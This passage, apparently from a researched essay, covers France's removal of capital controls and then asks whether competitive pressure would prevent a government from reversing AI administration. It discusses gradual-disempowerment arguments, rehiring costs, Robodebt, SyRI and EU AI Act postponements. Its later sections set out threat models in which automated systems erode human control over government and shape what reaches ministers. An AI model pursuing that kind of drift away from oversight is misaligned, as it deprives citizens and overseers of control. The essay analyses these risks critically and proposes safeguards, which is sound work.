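The model gives little support to the programme France actually adopted, because the Socialists relied less on new taxes than on higher wages and a shorter working week, which directly increased employers' costs. A well-designed tax would not have protected the franc either, because savers who expect a devaluation sell francs whether or not they expect their taxes to rise.

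### Removing the exchange controls, 1984–1990

According to Abdelal, the government began to loosen the controls of March 1983 at the end of that year and continued in the summer and autumn of 1984. It started with the limits on travel spending and the currency booklet, which had annoyed its own middle-class voters most. In 1985 it again allowed borrowers to issue bonds in francs on the international market.

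Drumetz divides the process into three steps. Between 1984 and 1986 the government freed trade-related payments, and by the end importers could protect themselves against currency movements without restriction. From 1986 it opened most financial transactions. Residents could freely buy shares listed abroad, without going through the separate currency market, and could buy foreign property. From 1987 firms and households could borrow up to 50 million francs abroad, and the government removed that ceiling a year later.

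The last step removed the controls that had mattered most during the crises. From 1986 French banks could lend francs to non-residents, but only up to the amount non-residents had deposited with them. In 1989 the government lifted this limit and let residents hold accounts abroad. A decree that December abolished the remaining controls, and from January 1990 capital could move freely.

The Socialists began the work and later finished it. In between, from 1986 to 1988, Jacques Chirac's conservative government continued it, although Abdelal finds that the pace slowed.

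Many people had feared that savers would rush to send their money abroad. The table gives Drumetz's figures for purchases of businesses and securities, with money leaving France shown as negative.

| Billions of euros | 1980 | 1985 | 1989 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French direct investment abroad | −2.0 | −3.1 | −17.7 |
| Foreign direct investment in France | 2.1 | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| French purchases of foreign securities | −1.3 | −3.4 | −6.0 |
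| Foreign purchases of French securities | 1.5 | 12.3 | 29.1 |

French companies invested far more abroad, but foreigners bought so many French securities that more money came in than went out. Inflation had fallen by then, and the state had modernised the market for its bonds. By the end of 1992 non-residents held 35 per cent of the government's tradable debt, up from almost none in the 1970s. The state could now borrow from foreigners in francs, so a devaluation would no longer automatically increase what it owed them. But it now also had many foreign creditors who could sell its bonds at any time.

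### Whether France had to give up its controls

Goodman and Pauly studied the removal of capital controls in Japan, West Germany, Italy and France. They argue that the growth of international financial markets and the spread of companies across borders allowed firms to evade controls or threaten to leave, which made controls more costly to enforce and less effective. They deny that ideology or changes in political power explain why so many countries acted in the same period. In a note on how strictly Italy could enforce its controls, they report that officers at Milan airport arrested the archbishop of Brescia in 1985 for trying to take Italian currency worth 20,000 dollars on a Christmas mission to Africa.

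They also suggest that controls may hurt the people they are meant to help. A bank can move its business to London, but most workers cannot move with it. If controls discourage investment, workers may bear most of the cost.

Abdelal replies that a trend towards mobile capital cannot explain why governments signed rules requiring them to keep it mobile. He attributes those rules largely to Frenchmen. Until the early 1980s, France had led the resistance to freeing capital within the European Community. Delors became president of the European Commission in January 1985. A directive of November 1986 required member states to free many more capital transactions, and another in June 1988 extended the requirement to all of them. At West Germany's insistence, the 1988 directive applied to money moving to or from any country.

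In 1989, a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of rich countries, extended similar rules to short-term capital. Henri Chavranski, a French Treasury official, chaired the committee. In 1995, Michel Camdessus, by then head of the IMF, proposed giving the Fund authority over capital movements too. The plan failed, mainly because the United States Congress opposed it after the financial crises of 1997 and 1998.

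Abdelal gives several reasons for the French change of mind. Pascal Lamy, Delors's chief of staff, told him the left had come to see that exchange controls weighed most on the middle classes, while the rich and well connected got their money out anyway. France also wanted West Germany to agree to a monetary union. It was already following the Bundesbank's interest rates and hoped a union would give it a say in them. Chancellor Kohl agreed to set up a committee on monetary union only when France accepted free capital movements in June 1988, and Lamy called capital freedom "the price to pay".

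These explanations rely heavily on interviews from 2004 with men who had promoted the rules and had reason to present them as a considered choice. The order in which France removed its controls is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory. The government began with the controls on tourists, whereas one would expect it to start with those on large companies if firms' threats to leave had driven the process. It also kept the ban on lending francs to foreigners until near the end, and fully lifted it only after the last realignment, in January 1987. The gap between Paris and London interest rates shows that this ban had worked well in 1981–1983, so the government seems to have kept its most useful control until it no longer planned to devalue.

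France's monetary policy had also changed by then. France now followed German interest rates, so it had less need of capital controls. Obstfeld and Taylor find the same pattern over more than a century, with countries usually resorting to controls when they wanted both a stable exchange rate and their own monetary policy.

Goodman and Pauly better explain why Japan and Italy moved in the same direction, since the opinions of French Socialists are very unlikely to have swayed the Japanese government, while Abdelal better explains why Europe adopted binding rules. He acknowledges the pressure, writing that many French policymakers, including Mitterrand, had simply given in to capital flight. But French leaders then used that experience to argue for rules that made it much harder for any later government to tighten controls by decree, as ministers had in May 1981. Abdelal estimates that by 2005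 the European and OECD rules covered 70 to 80 per cent of the world's capital flows.

### Large welfare states and what investors watch

If owners moved their capital abroad in response to every policy they disliked, generous welfare states should have shrunk as borders opened. Thomas Paster asks how capitalist societies came to have social benefits and workers' rights, given the power employers are supposed to have.

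Geoffrey Garrett's *Partisan Politics in the Global Economy* (1998) tested whether the strength of left-wing parties and unions still affected public spending and economic results, using statistical models and yearly figures for fourteen industrial democracies from 1966 to 1990. Where the parties and unions were both strong, governments went on spending more even as trade and capital movements grew, and their economies did about as well as others. Garrett argues that unions which represent most workers can agree to hold down wages in return for social protection. Owners of capital then get stable costs and industrial peace, so they have less reason to move it abroad.

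France did not have unions of that kind. Its confederations competed with one another, and the government had to freeze wages by law in 1982. So Garrett's evidence suggests that a left-wing programme could survive in an open economy, though not necessarily one based on large wage increases with no agreement on what would follow them. His data also stop in 1990, the year France finished removing its capital controls, and for much of the period they cover, capital was less mobile than it later became.

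For *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003), Layna Mosley interviewed and surveyed professional fund managers about what they cared about, then tested statistically which policies affected the interest rates governments paid on their bonds. In rich countries, investors concentrated on a few broad indicators, above all inflation and the budget deficit. They paid much less attention to how a government divided its spending or whom it taxed. In poorer countries, where they worried that a government might not repay them, they examined its policies in much more detail.

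Her findings help explain which parts of the 1981 programme survived. French workers kept their fifth week of holiday and the right to retire at 60, and investors still bought French bonds in large quantities a few years later. But limits on inflation and the deficit also restrict individual policies. A government that has to bring inflation down from 14 per cent cannot raise wages as it likes, and a limit on the deficit also limits new public jobs. Investors may not care whether a state spends its money on pensions or defence, but the deficit limit still constrains voters who want more of both.

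Evidence from bond markets also gives an incomplete picture of a currency crisis, because a speculator who expects the franc to fall by 8 per cent next week can sell it without studying the French budget.

### Why France was exposed

The size of capital flows does not explain France's trouble. Obstfeld and Taylor measure the average size of each country's current account surplus or deficit. For France between 1974 and 1989 it was 0.8 per cent of GDP, compared with 2.2 per cent for their twelve countries and 3.2 per cent for Denmark. France depended less on foreign money than most of its neighbours over the whole period, but depended on it heavily in 1982.

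France was exposed to market pressure because it had promised to hold its exchange rate while inflation was high, trade was in deficit and its reserves were borrowed. The promise gave speculators a specific rate to bet against, and inflation made the promise hard to believe. Denmark had made the same promise but had already slowed its wage increases by March 1983.

The trade deficit and the borrowed reserves limited how long France could wait. Stasse's change of advice between March and July 1983 is some evidence that this shortage of foreign currency mattered most.

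In the 1992 crisis, France had free capital movements but also low inflation and improving trade. The Banque de France still lost large reserves, so a fixed exchange rate and mobile capital were enough to provoke an attack on the franc. Unlike in 1981–1983, the government kept the franc's central rate.

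## Whether similar pressure would stop a government from reversing AI administration

Suppose a country has adopted AI administration, in which AI systems make or largely determine decisions that officials used to make, such as whether to approve a benefit claim, audit a tax return or grant a building permit. Voters come to dislike it and elect a government that promises to bring back human officials. Some writers on AI risk give reasons to think the government could not keep this promise for long, because countries that kept their AI systems would overtake its own. Many observers drew a similar lesson from France in 1983, when pressure from abroad seemed to force the government to replace the economic policy that voters had chosen.

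### The argument from competition

The fullest version of this argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which begins with why states serve their citizens. Elections are one reason, but states also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so they have had to educate them and grant them rights. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI systems take over this work, the state needs its citizens less and has little besides elections to keep it responsive to them. The paper suggests that the nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its taxpayers.

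They give three reasons why governments would accept this. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind those that hand more power to AI. AI systems can also work without breaks and may cost less than officials in the long run. Rulers may also like AI systems because those that work as intended do not take bribes, build up their own power or object on grounds of conscience.

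The same incentives would work against a government that tried to reverse AI administration. Kulveit and colleagues write that limits on AI usually sacrifice something of value, and that the more they sacrifice, the more people will try to get around them. If only some countries accept the sacrifice, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose people have the least power. They quote an earlier paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which holds that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination.

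How long a country could hold out is less clear. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits what states can do overall, even if each can make uncompetitive choices for a time. France had a few weeks in March 1983, and a country that could hold out for thirty years would be under a very different kind of pressure.

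*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how dependence on AI could deepen. Once AI systems set the pace of business, people cannot follow events closely enough to supervise them, and a competitor needs more AI to keep up. This is plausible for firms that trade with one another at high speed, but less obviously true of a welfare office, which has no competitors and whose claimants cannot take their claims to another country.

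A country could lose control of its administration even if it had no rivals. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human judgement as slow and expensive and remove it to save money, and that the loss becomes irreversible once nobody can effectively contest the resulting decisions.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison with rentier states and recommends taxing the use of AI now, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens who pay little tax. It carelessly says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the last two. Norway also has large oil revenues but is a responsive democracy, so the source of a state's income does not determine how it treats its people.

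*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this whole family of scenarios for assuming that AI would keep improving without interruption even as the society around it weakened. If AI stopped improving, the gap between automated and human administration would stop widening. For a government that wanted to reverse course, the loss from giving up its AI systems would then be fixed and perhaps bearable.

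The argument is also too general, because competitive pressure differs between government activities. States compete directly in defence, where an army that decides more slowly than its enemy may lose, but they do not compete in the same way over housing benefit. A government could keep AI in its armed forces while returning benefit claims to officials, and its rivals would gain little. They would gain more if slower administration held back the whole economy or if paying the officials forced the state to neglect other things.

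### How the pressure would differ from March 1983

The comparison with France is an inference that none of these papers appears to make. The table lists six conditions that shaped the French decision and their likely equivalents under AI administration.

| | France, March 1983 | A government reversing AI administration |
|---|---|---|
| Who can leave, and how fast | Holders of francs, within days | Firms that want quicker decisions, over months or years |
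| Public price of the policy | The exchange rate and eurofranc rates, every working day | None for administration; bond yields react only indirectly |
| Foreign commitment with a deadline | The EMS band and short-term central-bank credit | Usually none |
| Lenders | Foreign banks and the European Community, in foreign currency | Mostly buyers of bonds in the country's own currency or in euros |
| What ministers know | Figures and forecasts chosen by advisers and the Treasury | Reports that AI systems may sort, summarise or draft |
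| Rebuilding what was lost | Reserves recovered within months | Trained staff could take years |

Holders of francs in March 1983 had a reason to hurry, because each sale used up reserves and made the next one more urgent.

A firm that dislikes slow permits has no such reason to leave before others do. Suppose an office staffed by people can decide 1,000 applications a month and receives 1,200, so its backlog grows by 200 a month. If firms take 200 applications a month to another country, the backlog stops growing and the remaining firms wait less than they otherwise would. These departures reduce the pressure on the office, whereas sales of francs increased the pressure on the central bank. The country still loses the investment, but it does not face a run, because each departure gives the remaining firms less reason to leave.

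It would also be hard to see the loss as it happened. Take an economy of 3,000 billion euros, about the size of France's today, and suppose that slower administration reduces growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. After one year, output is 3 billion euros lower than it would have been. Nobody could detect this, because statisticians often revise growth figures by more. After twenty years the gap is:

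*1.001²⁰ − 1 = 2.0 per cent, or about 60 billion euros at today's prices*

This is a serious loss, and it is closer than a currency crisis to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. A government would have plenty of time to change its methods, and speculators would have no fixed rate to attack, so they would not have the one-way bet they had against the franc. But if nobody notices the loss, it can't serve as a warning, and voters might never learn how much they had lost by preferring human officials.

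EMS membership imposed deadlines on France, because the Banque de France had only weeks to repay what it borrowed to defend the franc. No comparable agreement obliges a country to keep AI systems in its welfare offices. A country borrowing from the IMF could face similar pressure, because the Fund's conditions sometimes limit spending on public-sector pay. Under such a limit, rehiring officials would put the next loan instalment at risk, and the government would face a deadline much like those of 1983.

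The pressure also depends on the currency in which a government borrows. Britain and Japan borrow mainly in money that their own central banks issue. A euro-area member has no exchange rate of its own for speculators to attack, but it cannot issue euros as it chooses, so in this respect it is more like France in the early 1980s, which owed dollars. Lenders who lost confidence in it could sell its bonds within minutes. How likely they are to do so depends partly on how much the reversal would add to the deficit.

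### The cost of rehiring 100,000 officials

Suppose the government hires 100,000 officials, each costing 60,000 euros a year in pay and social contributions:

*100,000 × 60,000 euros = 6 billion euros a year*

*6 billion ÷ 3,000 billion = 0.2 per cent of output*

Estimates of the Socialists' expansion of 1981 and 1982 range from about 1 per cent of output to Fonteneau and Gubian's 1.7 per cent. Rehiring 100,000 people would cost between an eighth and a fifth as much, depending on the estimate. The Socialists created about 174,000 public and subsidised jobs as only one part of their programme.

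The true cost could be lower than 6 billion, because officials pay taxes on their salaries and the state would save what it had been spending on the AI systems. But the state would also have to train recruits and run both administrations side by side for a time, which could push the cost above 6 billion.

The effect on foreign trade would be tiny. If the officials spent a fifth of the money on imports, the trade balance would worsen by 1.2 billion euros, or 0.04 per cent of output, compared with nearly 1 per cent in the earlier calculation for France in 1982. This would not cause a shortage of foreign currency like the one that forced ministers to act in March 1983.

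Lenders would also have little reason to react. Mosley found that investors in rich countries watch inflation and the overall deficit far more closely than how a government divides its spending. A tax worth 0.2 per cent of output would pay for the officials and leave the deficit unchanged. If the government instead borrowed the money every year at 3 per cent interest, it would owe about 69 billion euros after ten years, or 2.3 per cent of today's output.

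A much larger reversal would be harder to afford: at the same cost per official, rehiring 500,000 would take 1 per cent of output, and rehiring 850,000 would take 1.7 per cent, as much as the whole French expansion but repeated every year. A state would need to rehire that many only if AI had already replaced a very large part of its staff, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. The manageable cost calculated for 100,000 officials therefore applies to an early or partial reversal.

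High debt would make it more expensive to alarm lenders:

*extra interest a year = debt × rise in the interest rate*

With debt equal to a year's output, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the interest rate eventually costs 6 billion euros a year, as much as employing the officials. A one-point rise eventually costs 30 billion a year, or 15 billion if debt is 50 per cent of output and 45 billion if it is 150 per cent. If an eighth of the debt falls due each year, the government pays 3.75 billion of the 30 billion in the first year and more as it replaces old bonds. A heavily indebted government that already had a large deficit would be wise to raise the tax before hiring the officials.

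These sums exclude AI's effect on the rest of the budget. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate how automation changes public spending and tax revenue as shares of output. In its benchmark scenario, output grows by 14 per cent. If the state provides the same services, spending falls by 2.45 percentage points relative to output, while the tax base weakens by 0.91 points, so pressure on the budget falls by 1.54 points. The state could then expand its services by 7.3 per cent without adding to the pressure. But if services grow with demand, they grow by 11.3 per cent and the pressure rises.

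In the model's least favourable scenario, private firms experience a small automation shock and public services are not automated, but the state could still expand its services by 1.1 per cent. If those services cost a fifth of output, the expansion is worth 0.22 per cent of output, slightly more than the 100,000 officials would cost. The comparison is rough, because the model allows for additional services, while the officials would provide existing ones at a higher cost. But it suggests that a country could keep human officials and pay for them out of the gains from automation elsewhere.

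*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* also gives a reason to doubt that automating public services saves as much as expected. It finds cases in which services become cheaper to produce, but tax revenue falls so far relative to output that the budget worsens. This is probably because states tax wages more heavily than other income, and an official who loses his job stops paying tax on his salary. All these results depend on the model's assumptions, and no country has yet automated enough of its administration to test them.

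### Governments that withdrew automated systems

Several governments have abandoned automated systems or plans for them. The best-documented case is Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government used from about July 2015 to November 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits.

The system took a person's annual income figure from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The system counted her as earning 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she had no work. Unless she could show otherwise, it treated part of her benefit as a debt.

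According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Recipients of these demands forced the withdrawal with the help of the courts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Labor government that took office later, says the scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. Labor had campaigned on a promise to hold a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers. The inquiry uncovered new evidence, which led to a second and much larger settlement.

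The first settlement, in 2021, was about 112 million dollars. In June 2026 the court approved another 475 million, plus up to 60 million to administer the payments and 13.5 million in legal costs. Together the two settlements could cost about 660 million dollars, not counting any repayment of the debts. The Independent reports that the government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover 1.7 billion dollars, but that it led to the largest legal settlement in the country's history.

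Nobody appears to have documented a reaction in the bond or currency markets. A large one would be unlikely, because 660 million dollars is only a few hundredths of one per cent of Australia's annual output.

Robodebt is also the main example in *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), which argues that automated systems can take control from ministers by shaping what reaches them. Poor people had to disprove the debts the system assigned them, so few could challenge it effectively. The paper concludes that ministers were shielded from the consequences, and that a manual administration would have collapsed much sooner because of complaints.

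The judgment does not fit this explanation well. A tribunal had rejected the averaging method in numerous decisions, and the government had received legal advice that it was unlawful. The court says the position was certainly clear by 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended. The Labor government accused its predecessors of dismissing or ignoring warnings, and although Labor had a political interest in saying so, the court's account supports the accusation. Ministers received the warnings and were able to disregard them. French ministers could not have done this in March 1983, because although their advisers chose which indicators to emphasise, they could not have hidden a run on the franc.

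A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system the government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* explains that the law behind the system violated the right to respect for private life. The Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten, a group of human-rights lawyers, brought the case with others. The government announced on 23 April 2020 that it did not plan to appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*. The court did not order the government to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. Neither account gives a cost or mentions any response from investors.

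South Africa's government has resisted reversing automated administration. In 2020 it introduced a digital system to decide who could receive its Social Relief of Distress grant. In January 2025, in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, the High Court found the automated vetting unconstitutional. The government appealed, and allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal will hear the case.

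A finance ministry might fight to keep such a system because strict vetting holds down spending on the grant. If the courts require more generous vetting, the benefits could cost far more than the officials who check the claims, so the rehiring calculation would greatly understate the cost of reversal. That incentive would come from the state's own budget. Neither foreign competition nor a market reaction seems to have played a part in the case.

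Two British plans were abandoned in 2026 before they took effect. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, cancelled a digital identity card after nearly 3 million people had signed a petition against it. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) puts the projected cost at 1.8 billion pounds over three years and says the government will use the savings to reduce household electricity bills. It also reports doubts that the scheme was ever fully funded.

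In November, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) described reports that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people claiming universal credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. As described, neither plan would have let a machine decide a claim. Together they are evidence that a new government can abandon an unpopular digital project, and that doing so can even free up money. Neither report mentions a market reaction.

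None of these governments faced the pressure France faced, but the cases are an easy test of whether a government can reverse AI administration. The Australian and Dutch systems each did one narrow task, and the state still had officials who could do the rest. Courts stopped them because they broke the law. A lawful system that most people found quick and accurate and that dozens of offices relied on would have more defenders and be harder to replace. Robodebt lasted more than four years although its central method was unlawful, so even a bad system can last for years when its victims are poor and the harm does not show up in a daily market price.

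### The European Union's postponed duties

A slower kind of pressure may have affected European law. The AI Act of 2024 places duties such as risk management and human oversight on providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by sixteen months or more.

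The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among those uses. The Act's list also includes systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for benefits and essential services. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

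Public authorities may have even longer. The duties apply to a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if someone later makes significant changes to its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a benefits office installs a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the system does not have to comply until August 2030. Under the old timetable, a system installed that month would have had to comply from the start.

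Some public-sector tools, such as software that scores applications for public permits or licences, fall outside these duties. According to the regulation, bias in this software can keep certain groups from using public services. The regulation allows users of such tools to process sensitive personal data to look for bias, but it does not require them to look.

The official reasons for the delay are mostly practical. Recital 40, which justifies the new dates, says that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date risked significantly raising compliance costs. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which republishes the European Parliament's announcement, also refers to the missing standards and support measures. The regulation mentions competitiveness in a different recital, about companies that must follow both the AI Act and product-safety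 rules.

The European Commission gave competitiveness more prominence when it proposed the law. Its explanatory memorandum presents the proposal as part of a programme to make the Union more competitive and reduce the burden on people, businesses and administrations. Fear of falling behind therefore helped to put the changes on the agenda, but lawmakers did not give it as their reason for moving the dates. Their official reasons may leave out the real ones. If the lack of standards was the true obstacle, the new dates should hold once the standards are ready. A further postponement after that would be much stronger evidence of competitive pressure.

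No money had to leave Europe for this to happen. Data-protection authorities gave their opinion on the proposal in January 2026 and the law followed in July, which left time for debate that French ministers did not have in March 1983. The law weakened some rules but also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The delay also leaves a government free to rehire officials, but it lets authorities use AI systems for longer before they have to meet the Act's human oversight requirements. By then, more offices may depend on the systems, and fewer officials may remember how to work without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of gradual change, although one postponement is weak evidence for a general trend.

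### Lost staff and foreign suppliers

A government can change a budget in a year, but it cannot train an experienced tax inspector that quickly. Suppose a state has dismissed the 100,000 officials it now wants back. It can train 15,000 recruits a year, and 5 per cent of its new officials leave each year:

*officials next year = 0.95 × officials this year + 15,000*

After five years it has about 68,000, and it reaches 100,000 only in the eighth year. A government with a five-year term would face the voters with a third of the posts still empty. Its opponents could promise to stop hiring and return to AI, and this prospect might discourage recruits.

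Kulveit and colleagues describe a related problem in the wider economy. People and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so the skills become scarce before AI has fully taken over the work. In the civil service, fewer law graduates would prepare for administrative careers and fewer colleges would offer to train them. The state might have to rebuild its training system before it could rebuild its offices. In 1983 the Banque de France rebuilt much of its reserves within months, partly with borrowed money, but a state cannot borrow 100,000 experienced officials.

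The AI systems would have to keep running during those eight years, which would give their suppliers a strong bargaining position. If the state pays 1 billion euros a year for the systems and the suppliers double the price, the extra cost could reach 8 billion euros, more than a full year's pay for all the rehired officials. A careful contract could rule this out, but only if ministers had considered a later reversal when they signed it.

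Some companies hope to become hard to replace. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reports that in 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American software company, said its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". According to the paper, the company is steadily achieving this. Palantir's ambition does not prove that the government depends on it, but a state that ran its tax, health and welfare offices on one company's software would have to replace the software in all of them at once or keep paying for much of the old system while it moved one office at a time.

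For most countries the supplier would also be foreign. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that states increasingly have to choose which great power's data and computing infrastructure to depend on, and that this choice often overrides questions of accountability. It adds that a state may have legal authority over a system without the technical ability to check what it does. A minister could then order changes with no reliable way to check whether the supplier had made them.

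A foreign government that controlled the AI supplier could threaten to cut off the service. That would be the closest equivalent to the run on the franc, because a country could lose within a day something it would need years to replace. The threat would make a sudden reversal dangerous, but it would also be one of the best reasons to begin a gradual one.

A state can reduce these risks in advance. French ministers could tighten exchange controls at once in May 1981 because the law of 1966 had preserved that power. A government that adopts AI administration could likewise keep some officials deciding cases by hand. These officials could also check the systems' work and later train recruits. At the pay assumed earlier, 10,000 of them would cost 600 million euros a year, or 0.02 per cent of output.
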